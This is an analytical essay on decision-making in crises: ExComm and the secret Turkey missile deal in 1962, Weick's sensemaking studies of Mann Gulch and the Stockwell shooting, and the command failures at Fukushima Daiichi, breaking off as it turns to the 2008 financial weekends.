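Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday, October 20, before ExComm formally existed. He established the committee on Monday, and Zelikow and May, who edited the transcripts, date its first meeting under that name to Tuesday the 23rd. Its members had already shaped the options he chose from.

The committee had even less control over the final settlement. On the 27th it argued for hours about Khrushchev's two messages. When the discussion stalled, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen went to another room and drafted a reply that accepted the first offer and ignored the demand about Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin privately and told him the missiles in Turkey would be gone soon after the crisis. Only the president and a few senior advisers knew about this assurance.

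In the memoir, Robert Kennedy says he told Dobrynin that there could be no deal over the missiles in Turkey. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that the original diary had described them as part of the deal and that he had edited this out. The exchange stayed secret for about 25 years, according to The American Scholar's review of *Nuclear Folly*. Janis therefore held up the group as a model without knowing one of the terms that ended the crisis. This is a good reason to share Welch's doubts about scores based on the early published accounts.

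Open discussion still deserves some credit for the missile trade, because Kennedy's advisers raised the idea a week before he used it. On 20 October McNamara said the United States might have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed offering the missiles in Turkey along with the American base at Guantánamo. Kennedy refused to give up the base but said he might discuss the missiles later.

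Stevenson's suggestion drew an extremely strong reaction from some of the other officials. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson and the Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kornbluh, 2022) describes how he fared after the crisis. Officials who see a colleague punished for an unpopular suggestion are less likely to make one themselves, even if the leader quietly adopts the colleague's idea.

### Dangers that the advisers did not know about

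Soviet nuclear warheads arrived in Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). On 20 October, more than two weeks after the warheads arrived, George Ball, the under secretary of state, suggested that photographs taken during a blockade might show that there were none on the island.

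The advisers also did not know that the Soviet force had short-range nuclear weapons, which it could have used against an invasion, so an attack was more dangerous than even its opponents realized. Kennedy's decision was reasonable on the evidence he had, but he was also lucky that a fact he did not know supported the option he chose.

Recent work in Soviet archives suggests that Soviet troops in Cuba were less likely to use nuclear weapons on their own than had been feared. Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the brink*, conclude that the troops had no authority to launch nuclear missiles at the United States without an order from Moscow. They also doubt that the troops had authority to use the shorter-range weapons (quoted in Haas, 2023, *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis*). On the night of 22–23 October, Soviet leaders debated using those weapons against an invasion, then ordered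 their commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons without an order from Moscow.

Orders from Moscow did not guarantee control, however. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 on the 27th without Moscow's approval. The defence minister reported it to Khrushchev in a document now available through the Wilson Center. On the same day, another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory in the far north, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to help the pilot carried nuclear-tipped missiles. We Are The Mighty's *New declassified Russian documents change the history of the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists this among the close calls because two of the American fighters narrowly avoided meeting Soviet aircraft.

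That night American ships and planes forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to crew accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the tower into searchlights and gunfire from low-flying planes, and apparently thought that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

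The evidence for this is good but indirect. Savitsky died before the story became public. Arkhipov gave one public talk about the night, in 1997, and said only that a commander in that position could have dived and used his weapons. The men who reported the order were not on the tower to hear it. Even so, the episode weakens the case that good deliberation produced the outcome. Kennedy's group had discussed how the navy should use practice depth charges to signal to submarines, but it could not weigh the risk of a nuclear torpedo it knew nothing about.

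### What can one peaceful ending prove?

Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Historians still disagree about how great the danger was. Theodore Voorhees argues that there was never much, while the Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that recent overviews tend to treat the crisis as a near-catastrophe avoided by luck.

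If the risk of war was anywhere near Kennedy's estimate, the peaceful ending is weak evidence that the process was good. Suppose careful deliberation either raised the chance of avoiding war from 50% to 80% or made no difference, and someone initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. After seeing the crisis end peacefully, that person should be only about 62% confident that deliberation helped (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5)).

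Deliberation could plausibly have helped. A blockade gave Khrushchev several days to reconsider, and Robert Kennedy says that his brother kept asking whether the Soviets had had enough time to react soberly. Bombing would have killed Russians before Khrushchev could decide anything. But the peaceful ending also required Khrushchev to back down, and American deliberations could not ensure that. Gibson is sceptical about how much the process matters. In *Telling, but Perhaps not Believing*, he compared 1962 with the war in Afghanistan and predicted that if Afghanistan ended worse, the quality of deliberation would probably explain less of the difference than people would think in hindsight.

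The evidence that time changed the choice is much stronger, because the records show the advisers moving from one option to another as they learned more. But time alone was not enough. Khrushchev had months to plan the deployment. A Soviet general told him that palm trees would hide the missiles. By July, officers in Cuba had found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground, but Radchenko and Zubok report that this news apparently never reached him. American intelligence also had months, yet it advised Kennedy four times in 1962 that the Soviets would not put offensive weapons in Cuba. Kennedy's extra days helped because his advisers used them to find problems with the air strike and told him before he had to decide.

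## What happens when a crisis fits no familiar category?

Kennedy's advisers argued about what to do, but they agreed from the first morning on what they faced, because they had photographs of the missile sites. In other crises, people have to act before they know what is happening. Suppose two hundred people in a town fall ill overnight. If the cause is bad food, officials should recall it. If it is a gas leak, they should evacuate the district, but if it is an infection, an evacuation would spread it. Comparing these plans will not help officials until they have some idea of the cause.

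Researchers who study organizations call this earlier task sensemaking. *Organizing and the process of sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) defines it as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and act on. People do this by fitting *cues*, the details in front of them, into a *frame*, a category drawn from past experience. This works well while the present resembles the past, which is also when expert intuition is most reliable.

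### Acting in order to understand

People often cannot understand a crisis until they do something and see what happens. Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, argued that this creates a dilemma, because the same action can make the crisis worse. Suppose an engineer on an electricity grid sees strange readings from a substation. Disconnecting it would show whether the fault is there or in the sensors, which she cannot learn by doing nothing, but it would also push more current onto lines that may already be close to failing.

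Acting also commits people to their first explanation. Weick thought this happens most when they act freely, in public and in a way they can't undo. If the engineer tells reporters that the sensors are faulty, she has a reason to defend that view, and the possibility that the readings are accurate may be the last one she considers.

Weick's main example is the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. Managers had kept the dangerous process secret, partly to avoid alarming anyone. During the leak, staff switched the warning siren off after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes. Weick concluded that the commitment to secrecy had blinded them to the value of an alarm. They may instead have considered using the siren and made a terrible decision not to, for fear of panic.

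Commitment also has benefits, because a firm explanation gives confused people somewhere to start. Weick's argument is therefore a reason to choose first steps that people can reverse and to make early public statements that leave room for being wrong.

### Thirteen deaths at Mann Gulch

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993), the best-known study of failed sensemaking, analyses a forest fire in Montana. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed at Mann Gulch at about 4.10 pm on 5 August 1949. Their only radio smashed on landing. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Jim Harrison, a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours, joined them.

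After supper, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and began to worry that the thick forest nearby was a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew across the gulch and down towards the river. Dodge and Harrison stopped to eat, and Dodge returned to the front of the line at 5.40. He then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead, coming towards them.

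Dodge turned the men around and led them uphill through tall grass. The flames behind them were soon 30 feet high and moving at about seven miles an hour. He shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned, because the main fire would have no fuel there. They all ran for the ridge instead, and thirteen of them died. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two men, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, escaped through a crevice at the top.

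Weick thinks the men believed for too long that the fire was small. The flames looked fierce, but the foreman, Dodge, was eating supper and one of the crew was taking photographs, so the fire didn't seem serious. When that belief proved wrong, they had nothing to replace it. Only Dodge had seen the fire cross the gulch, so to the others he seemed to be turning away from the safety of the river for no reason.

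The crew's roles broke down at the same time. Normally the foreman picked the route, and the second in command walked at the back, repeating orders and checking that everyone understood them. With Hellman in front, nobody did this. The men spread out, and one of them tried to take over the lead. Then Dodge ordered them to drop their tools, which in Weick's view left them wondering whether they were still firefighters. Without clear roles, the men could not make sense of his orders, and this confusion destroyed what was left of his authority. By the time he lit the escape fire, they thought he had gone mad.

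Weick proposed four sources of resilience. Each would have changed something different at Mann Gulch.

| Source | What it means | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | Combining familiar knowledge in new ways | Dodge knew that fire needs fuel and that crews sometimes light backfires. Men used to improvising might have seen what he was doing. |
| Keeping the role structure in mind | Knowing everyone's job well enough to take it over | Someone at the back would have repeated orders, and others would have looked for escape routes. |
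| An attitude of wisdom | Treating what one knows as incomplete | The men would have treated the "10:00 fire" as a guess and questioned it when the flames grew. |
| Respectful interaction | Trusting others' reports, reporting honestly and taking one's own view seriously | Dodge might have told them that the fire had crossed the gulch, and they might have trusted him enough to lie down. |

Most of these would have had to be in place before the men started running. Dodge had no time to build trust with a crew who hardly knew him, although briefly explaining why he was burning the grass might still have helped. The Forest Service later added the escape fire to its firefighter training, which is more dependable than hoping a frightened crew will understand a new idea at once.

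### One book and two witnesses

Weick took the facts from *Young Men and Fire* (1992) by Norman Maclean, who started collecting documents 27 years after the fire, long after Dodge had died. Maclean interviewed Sallee and Rumsey, the only living witnesses, and walked the gulch with them in 1978. He found that their memories matched the physical evidence less well for events before they reached safety than for events afterward, and Weick's argument depends mainly on the earlier events. In 1951 an investigator had persuaded both men and a ranger to change their testimony about the timing. The official time of the deaths, 5.56, comes from Harrison's watch, but another recovered watch read 5.42.

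Two fire scientists, Frank Albini and Richard Rothermel, helped Maclean reconstruct the last sixteen minutes. They ran their fire-spread models in reverse to find what kind of fire would have matched the evidence of its progress, including the witnesses' reports. This can show that the story is physically plausible, but it doesn't independently check those reports, because the calculation relied on them.

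*Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post, questions whether Weick's empirical analyses are right, given how much theory and practical advice rests on them. Weick defends the evidence by saying that Maclean's combination of sources guards against 12 of 15 standard threats to validity. That defence covers Maclean's facts, but not Weick's inference from them about what the dead men were thinking. Even without a crisis of identity, they may have ignored Dodge because they could not hear him over the fire, or because walking into flames looked like suicide.

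The survivors' behavior is also weak evidence. Weick notes that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, which he thinks kept their fear under control. But they also disobeyed Dodge and ran, as the dead men did, and some of the dead may have stayed together too. On a slope of about 37 degrees, even a well-organized crew might not have reached the ridge before the fire. Weick's account is most convincing in its narrower claim that a solution was available but only the man who thought of it understood it.

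### Certain and wrong at Stockwell

Most of the men at Mann Gulch had no idea at the end what was happening, whereas the police in the 2005 Stockwell shooting wrongly thought they knew exactly what was happening. On 21 July, four men tried and failed to bomb London's transport network, two weeks after suicide bombers had killed 52 people there. Police linked one suspect, Hussain Osman, to a block of nine flats with a shared front door. The next morning Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician who lived in the block, left for work, and 33 minutes later two officers shot him dead on an Underground train.

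The Independent Police Complaints Commission reconstructed the morning in *Stockwell One* (2007). "James", who led the officers following de Menezes, and "Laurence", one of those officers, are pseudonyms.

| Time | What the surveillance officers thought | What commanders and armed officers heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9.33 | An officer in a van says it is worth someone else having a look. | |
| 9.39 | James sees a good possible likeness to Osman. A second officer cannot identify the man. | |
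| 9.46–9.47 | An officer on the bus cannot identify him either. | A tactical adviser's note-taker writes that the man has been discounted. |
| From 9.47 | The man gets off the bus, runs back and queues to board again. One officer sees a likeness. Laurence glimpses his full face and tells James that it is not Osman. | The commander, Cressida Dick, hears "it is him" and that he is very jumpy. |
| By about 9.55 | Dick asks how certain they are, as a percentage. James calls it a ridiculous question and does not pass on Laurence's view. | Dick hears that they cannot give a percentage but believe it is Osman. Police stand down a team that was going to question the man. |
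| 10.03 | An officer at Stockwell thinks it is possibly Osman but is unsure. | The leader of the armed team hears that it is "definitely our man". |

None of the surveillance officers had positively identified de Menezes, and they called him an unidentified male in every entry of their log. But the commanders and the armed officers all believed the team had identified him.

Dick and the armed officers also understood the order to stop de Menezes differently. After the attacks of September 2001, the police had developed a plan for suicide bombers, Operation Kratos, which allowed a shot to the head without warning. According to *Organizing to Counter Terrorism* (Colville, Pye and Carter, 2013), nobody formally announced that this was a Kratos operation, but the armed officers had good reason to think it was. They had special ammunition, and their briefing had warned them to trust the control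 room and to expect unusual tactics. Dick wanted them to stop and detain him, but one of the two officers who later fired took the order to mean that a bomber was about to blow up a train. When de Menezes stood up in the carriage and walked towards them, both officers thought he was about to detonate a bomb. Both also described his denim jacket as bulky.

*The contraction of meaning* (Cornelissen, Mantere and Vaara, 2014) argues that talk, emotion and physical cues reinforced one another until the officers stopped considering other explanations. In IEDP's *When Bad Framing Leads to Bad Group Decisions and Fatal Actions*, Cornelissen adds that the officers' subtle cues to one another, combined with their distress, convinced them that they were facing a bomber. Passengers also run back to a bus after getting off at the wrong stop, but an officer who already suspects a bomber is less likely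 to think of that.

Poor communication, rather than hardened beliefs, explains some of the mistake. One officer's radio failed, and the control room was so noisy that people had to shout. Dick never heard Laurence's doubt, so she could not have dismissed it.

Passing on only the reports that support a theory can mislead a commander even if each report is honest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a man is the suspect, and five officers each take a separate look. An officer would say "possibly him" 70% of the time if he is the suspect and 40% of the time if he isn't. Three say "possibly" and two say "no". A commander who hears all five reports should put the chance at about 25%. A commander who hears only the three "possibly" reports, and does not know about the others, will put it at about 57%.

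Because police believed they had identified the man, they also stood down the team that could have questioned him and perhaps corrected the mistake. The armed officers were not yet close enough to take over.

### Beyond the famous disasters

Other studies of sensemaking also concern disasters. *A "worldview" of disaster* examines the 1994 South Canyon fire in Colorado, and the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013 prompted Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) to write *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*. Choosing cases because they ended in disaster makes it hard to tell what caused the deaths. If 95% of all crews keep their first view of a fire, and changing it makes no difference to safety, there is still a 77% chance that five disasters picked at random would all involve crews that kept their first view.

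A better test would put many crews through the same simulated emergency, in which the obvious first diagnosis is wrong. Researchers would introduce evidence against it at fixed times and measure how long each crew took to change its mind. They would also need emergencies in which the first diagnosis is right, because a crew that abandons every diagnosis at the first odd reading is dangerous too. Keinan's threatened students answered too early, but his experiment did not test whether they would give up an answer that began to look wrong.

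### Signs that the first explanation is failing

Repeated surprises are a warning even when each one is easy to explain. Suppose a fire crew is 99% sure that a fire is small, and that a certain kind of surprise happens in 10% of small fires and 50% of large ones. After one such surprise, the crew should still be about 95% sure the fire is small, so carrying on may be reasonable. After three independent surprises, it should be only about 44% sure. The crew would be wrong to explain each one away and go back to 99%. Keeping a written list of surprises would make that mistake less likely.

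Another warning sign is an explanation that keeps needing more assumptions. Suppose the evidence fits a small fire only if the wind has briefly made the flames look worse, the foreman has misread the map and the smoke is coming from somewhere else. If each assumption has a 70% chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 34%.

Weick's 1988 argument suggests that leaders can also note who has publicly and irreversibly committed to an explanation, and ask someone else to review it.

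Leaders can also say in advance what would change their minds. At Mann Gulch, Dodge could have told the crew before they set off that if the fire crossed the gulch, it was no longer a 10:00 fire and they should head for bare or burned ground. They would then have been more likely to know why he turned them around. Neither Mann Gulch nor Stockwell is a test of this practice, but it takes little effort and leaders can start it before anyone has a reputation to defend.

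The agreed sign should usually trigger a fresh look rather than an automatic response, as the loss of the U-2 did for Kennedy. At Stockwell, police could have agreed to treat anyone leaving the flats as unidentified until two officers who had seen his face said he was Osman. Dick was right to ask how sure the team was, but a percentage was hard to give. Questions about which officers had seen the man's face, and whether any of them thought he was someone else, would have been easier to answer.

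## Who decided what at Fukushima Daiichi, and what went wrong?

In March 2011, engineers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station believed for hours that a cooling system was working when it had stopped, whereas the police at Stockwell acted on a false belief for about half an hour. Ministers in Tokyo, who knew even less about the reactors than the engineers did, were deciding whom to evacuate and whether the plant's staff should cool the reactors with seawater.

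The station is on Japan's northeast coast and belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three of its six reactors, Units 1 to 3, were running on 11 March. They shut down automatically when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. A tsunami more than 15 metres high then knocked out almost all of the station's electricity, and all three cores melted.

On paper, it was clear who was in charge. The supervisor in each control room ran the reactors and had to ask for direction only when an action would have large effects or involve other control rooms. Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, led the station's emergency response centre, which had a video link to TEPCO's headquarters in Tokyo. Government officials were supposed to coordinate the wider response from an "off-site centre" about 5 km away, using powers delegated by the prime minister, Naoto Kan.

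The off-site centre soon failed, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the cabinet had set up. Damaged roads and heavy traffic kept some staff from reaching the centre. Those who got there ran short of power, food, water and fuel, and finally had to leave because the building had no filters to keep out radioactive material. The delegation of authority to the local headquarters failed too. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, part of the committee's final report, describes how officials from the nuclear regulator took the papers to Kan's office on the first evening but missed their chance to get his approval. The head of the local headquarters ordered evacuations as if he had the authority.

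### Why a reactor that has shut down still needs water

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel is still decaying. An hour after shutdown, this decay heat is a little over 1% of full power. In a reactor the size of Unit 1, that is about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away at least 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel overheats and melts. Very hot fuel rods also react with steam to make hydrogen, which can leak into the building and explode.

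The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three systems that can cool reactors like these without mains power. When these systems stop, staff can use fire engines to pump in water, but only after lowering the pressure inside the reactor, which may be about 70 times that of the atmosphere and far too high for a fire engine's pump. They lower it by releasing steam into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If the pressure in the containment rises too far, they have to vent it, releasing gas and some radioactive material into the open air, to stop it from failing.

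| March 2011 | At the plant | In Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 11, 14.46 | The earthquake strikes and Units 1 to 3 shut down. | |
| About 15.37 | The tsunami cuts the power. Unit 1's isolation condenser stops. | |
| 17.42 | | Banri Kaieda, the industry minister, asks Kan to declare a nuclear emergency. |
| 19.03 | | The government declares the emergency. It later orders evacuation within 3 km. |
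| Saturday 12, morning | Kan visits. Workers try to vent Unit 1. | The government extends the evacuation to 10 km. |
| 15.36 | Unit 1's building explodes. | That evening the zone grows to 20 km. |
| Soon after 19.00 | Yoshida receives a request to stop injecting seawater into Unit 1. | Kan's office is reviewing the risks. |
| Sunday 13, 2.42 | Operators switch off a cooling system at Unit 3. Water injection resumes at 9.25. | |
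| Monday 14, 11.01 | Unit 3's building explodes. | That night, ministers begin to fear that TEPCO will abandon the plant. |
| Tuesday 15 | Unit 4's building explodes. Most of the staff leave temporarily. | Kan sets up a joint headquarters at TEPCO. |

### A cooling system that nobody could see

An isolation condenser cools a reactor by passing its steam through a tank of cold water and returning the condensed water to the core. Unit 1's condenser started automatically six minutes after the earthquake. According to the Investigation Committee's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, operators stopped it because they worried that it would cool the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. They then opened and closed a valve three times to keep the pressure steady. The condenser was working normally until the tsunami cut the power. Fail-safe circuits then closed its valves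 completely or almost completely.

Most of the control panel was dark, so the operators could not see this. When some indicators came back, the operators began to doubt that the condenser was working, and eventually switched it off. The Investigation Committee thought this decision was not necessarily wrong, but the operators did not properly report it to Yoshida's centre. Staff there and at headquarters missed many other chances to notice the problem. High pressure in the containment eventually convinced Yoshida that the condenser had failed, but not until around midnight, about eight hours after the tsunami.

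The shift supervisor had the authority to act much sooner but lacked the information to do so, and Yoshida's team did not hear about the operators' doubts. IRSN (2015), France's nuclear safety institute, used Weick's work on sensemaking to study the accident and warned that a break in communication between the control room and the emergency centre can have dramatic consequences.

The mistake delayed venting Unit 1 and injecting water by other means, which did not start until more than twelve hours after the tsunami. The Investigation Committee could not say whether faster action would have prevented the explosion.

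### Thirteen hours to open a vent

Yoshida ordered preparations for venting Unit 1 soon after midnight, and the government agreed within about two hours. But the pressure did not fall until about 14.30. Workers had to find a way to open valves without power, in the dark and in dangerous radiation, and they waited for confirmation that nearby residents had left. The decision took perhaps two hours, and carrying it out took most of the remaining time.

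Officials in Tokyo found it hard to tell a technical problem from hesitation. Kan flew to the plant on Saturday morning because he lacked information and thought he understood nuclear power better than his ministers did. His chief cabinet secretary had warned him that the trip might draw political criticism. The Investigation Committee found that the trip apparently did not delay the venting, and Kan said that meeting Yoshida had been useful. But the committee asked why he had not sent someone else. The visit was risky, took him away from the government's headquarters during a huge natural disaster, and came when the plant's staff had urgent work to do.

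### The question that became an order

At 17.55 on Saturday, Kaieda ordered TEPCO to inject seawater into Unit 1. When he told Kan a few minutes later, Kan asked whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction. The chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission did not rule it out, so Kan asked for a further review. Soon after 19.00, Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO engineer in the prime minister's office, telephoned Yoshida and urged him to stop injecting while the review went on.

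Yoshida had already started injecting water when Takekuro told him to stop. Yoshida announced over the video link that he was stopping, but had quietly told his staff to keep the water flowing. Kan approved the injection later that evening, so obeying Takekuro would probably have left the reactor without water for about an hour.

Yoshida was right on the evidence he had. Unit 1 had gone without proper cooling for most of a day, and getting water into it was far more urgent than better estimating a remote risk. The review was also unlikely to change the decision, because there was no other good source of water. The Investigation Committee criticized the experts around Kan because none of them pointed out that stopping was the greater danger. It also blamed TEPCO's managers for asking for a halt without much thought, just because the prime minister had raised a question.

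Kan had not told anyone to stop the water. A leader who only wants information can prevent such a misunderstanding by adding "carry on while you check". Yoshida's deception kept water going into the reactor, but it was a poor safeguard because it gave Tokyo false information about the water, which could have misled people making other decisions.

### Did TEPCO mean to leave?

By the night of 14 March, Unit 2 was in serious trouble. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, contacted ministers about moving people away from the plant. Kan and several ministers thought he wanted to withdraw everyone, which would have left the reactors and pools of used fuel unattended. TEPCO maintains that it always meant to keep the people it needed to control the reactors.

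The ministers debated until Shimizu arrived at about 4.00. They assumed that the pressure inside Unit 2's reactor was still dangerously high. The situation was still dangerous, but the Investigation Committee found that the pressure had been low enough for continuous water injection since about 1.00.

Kan told Shimizu that TEPCO could not withdraw, then went to its headquarters and demanded that it keep fighting. Later that morning about 650 people moved temporarily to the nearby Fukushima Daini station, and about 70 stayed. The partial evacuation fits TEPCO's account, but it does not settle what Shimizu meant during the night, because it happened after Kan's demand. Shimizu could have avoided much of the dispute by saying how many people would stay and what they would do.

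One clear benefit of the visit was that Kan's group discovered TEPCO had been watching the plant over a video link all along. The joint headquarters that Kan set up at TEPCO's headquarters seems to have greatly improved the flow of information, though he had proposed it for other reasons than to use the link. Officials at the industry ministry had also spent four days complaining that TEPCO was slow to tell them anything. Hardly any of them knew about the link, and no one thought to send staff to the company's headquarters.

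### Circles on a map

The government based its evacuation zones on distance from the plant. It also had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where the wind would carry radioactive material. The earthquake had cut the connection that supplied data on the actual release, so technicians ran the system with an assumed release of one unit per hour. The results showed the likely direction of the material, but not how large a dose to expect.

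Nobody used these forecasts when drawing the zones. The education ministry was responsible for SPEEDI, and the Investigation Committee found that the ministry's leading officials had not been invited to the discussions on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office. Many of the people in charge of the response also believed that SPEEDI was useless for evacuations without release data. The zones might have been the same even with the forecasts, but towns and residents could have used them to choose better routes and times. The benefit would have been limited, because the wind kept changing and nobody knew when the next large release would come.

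Orders to leave reached some towns late and gave few details. The evacuation of Futaba Hospital was the worst failure. One team in the prefecture's emergency centre arranged vehicles and another was supposed to find the remaining patients, but until 13 March neither thought it was responsible for locating every hospital patient in the zone. Some staff at the centre knew that most of Futaba's patients were bedridden, but this information did not reach everyone there who needed it. On 14 March patients travelled in vehicles that could not take them all the way, and ended up in a distant school gymnasium. The next day, rescuers missed 35 people in an annex because the hospital's director, who could have told them about these people, was waiting on a mountain road and never met them. More than 40 patients died during the evacuation or afterwards.

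### Was Kan interfering or filling a vacuum?

The case against Kan begins with the emergency declaration, which took 81 minutes, partly because he asked about the reactors and the law, and partly because he left for a meeting of party leaders. Unit 1 had no working cooling system at the time. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) concludes that he should have declared the emergency first and asked for details afterwards. His question about seawater then nearly stopped the injection. He and his closest advisers also met upstairs, away from the basement crisis centre where ministry officials were collecting information. The head of the crisis centre team was too busy with the earthquake and tsunami to attend every discussion, so the team could not keep track of what Kan's group had decided.

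In Kan's defence, the official system had already broken down. The off-site centre could not do its job, and the regulator's officials could not answer his questions on Friday. TEPCO's reports arrived late, and its engineers had misjudged Unit 1. Had Kan stayed in the background, he would have had to rely on people who were failing to inform him. Threat-rigidity theory would predict that he would take over more decisions, but the lack of reliable information would also explain it, and more simply.

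The Investigation Committee judged it inappropriate for the prime minister's office to lead the technical response from the outset. It thought the government should monitor the operator, TEPCO, and step in only if TEPCO's actions were inappropriate or inadequate. That is sensible in principle, but the government lacked the information to tell whether TEPCO was acting properly.

A separate commission appointed by parliament called the accident "manmade". It blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators, and traced the root causes to organizations and rules rather than any individual's competence, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Report*. This judgment concerns why the accident happened, so it does not excuse mistakes that Kan or anyone else made during it.

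An independent commission's report, the International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), calls what happened in 2011 a "management crisis" rather than crisis management. It found that the prime minister's office still lacked an effective command structure during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Japan had a different prime minister by then, which suggests that Kan's personality was not the whole problem.

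Kan was right to step in, but he often chose the wrong issues. His most useful intervention, the joint headquarters, gave the government better information. He could have had much of that benefit on the first night by sending a few trusted officials to TEPCO. His intervention in the choice of cooling water created a risk and contributed no new knowledge. Nobody took charge of the hospital evacuation, which needed a single coordinator for the several agencies involved.

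### The other power station

Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO station about 12 km to the south, also lost important cooling equipment in the tsunami. Its staff brought all four reactors to cold shutdown by 15 March. The Investigation Committee used Daini's response to judge what Daiichi's staff could have done better.

At Daiichi's Unit 3, operators worried that an emergency cooling system was running too slowly to inject enough water. They switched it off at 2.42 on 13 March before making sure they had another way to inject water. They then failed to lower the reactor's pressure enough to use the alternative, and no water went in for more than six hours. Only the operators and a few people in the emergency centre took part in the decision, and senior managers heard about it much later. Staff at Daini generally tested a replacement before switching to it, which one TEPCO employee called "the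 very natural thing to do."

At Unit 2, a cooling system kept running after the power failed, but nobody could control it. From early on 12 March it drew its water from a chamber that was also absorbing the reactor's heat, so it was bound to become less effective. Staff could have connected batteries to measure the chamber's temperature and pressure, but did not until 4.30 on 14 March. At Fukushima Daini, staff shared these readings every hour and started injecting water from another source while the original cooling system was still running.

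But Daini had kept some outside power, so this was not a controlled comparison. Its staff could see more, had more working equipment, and were probably under less stress. Daiichi's staff faced several failing reactors at once without power, and later explosions and high radiation. The committee accepted these differences but still judged Daiichi's response inappropriate. Its members also knew which station had melted down, so outcome bias may have made Daini's choices look better. The strongest criticisms concern steps that needed little power, such as testing the replacement first and telling senior managers before switching anything off, though even those are harder to remember when three reactors are failing.

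### Preparation, mistakes and the courts

A failure counts as one of preparation if people could not reasonably have fixed it after the tsunami struck. The off-site centre is a clear example. Another ministry had warned in February 2009 that the centre lacked protection from radiation, but the regulator did not install filters. The centre's designated substitute, the city hall in Minamisoma, was fully occupied with the earthquake response. The emergency plans had not allowed for a nuclear accident and an earthquake at the same time. Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* reports that the parliamentary commission described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

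The condenser was misread partly because staff at every level had not been prepared well enough to understand the system. Three other mistakes were made in the moment: not passing on the operators' doubts, switching off Unit 3's cooling without a tested replacement, and turning Kan's question into a request to stop.

Some of TEPCO's preparation worked. In 2007, an earthquake badly damaged the main office building at another TEPCO station and forced staff to manage the emergency outdoors. TEPCO therefore built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Daiichi, which opened in July 2010. Yoshida's team worked there during the accident eight months later.

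The inquiries disagree about whether the earthquake damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The parliamentary commission thought it might have broken some pipes, while the government's committee found no major damage, according to Eco-Business' *Final report of government investigation panel on Fukushima accident released*. The committee's evidence is fairly strong, because the reactor's pressure rose and fell as operators used the condenser valve, whereas a serious break would normally have made it drop quickly.

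Japanese courts have mainly considered responsibility for preparation. In 2022 a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13 trillion in a case brought by shareholders. The Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025 because they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports. In the criminal case, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants in March 2025. One of them was Takekuro, who had made the phone call about seawater, but the charges concerned the failure to prevent the accident.

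Evacuees have usually won damages from TEPCO but not from the state, which the Supreme Court found not liable in 2022. The Osaka District Court followed that ruling in September 2026. It said the accident might well have happened even if the government had used its regulatory powers, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*. TEPCO had to pay whether or not it had been negligent, so the award does not show that its managers decided badly.

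On 28 October 2026, the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay ¥63 million to 212 residents and again rejected the claim against the state, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported. Some plaintiffs had left areas where the government had not ordered an evacuation. The judges considered it reasonable to leave such areas for fear of radiation.

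## How were the weekend decisions of the 2008 financial crisis made?

Unlike those responding at Fukushima, who didn't know how long the reactors would hold out, American officials in the financial crisis of 2008 often knew their deadline to the hour. Investment banks borrowed much of their money overnight, and a bank whose lenders refused on Friday to renew their loans would run out of cash soon after it opened on Monday. Someone had to buy it, lend to it or close it before Asian markets opened on Sunday evening, New York time, which gave officials about two days.

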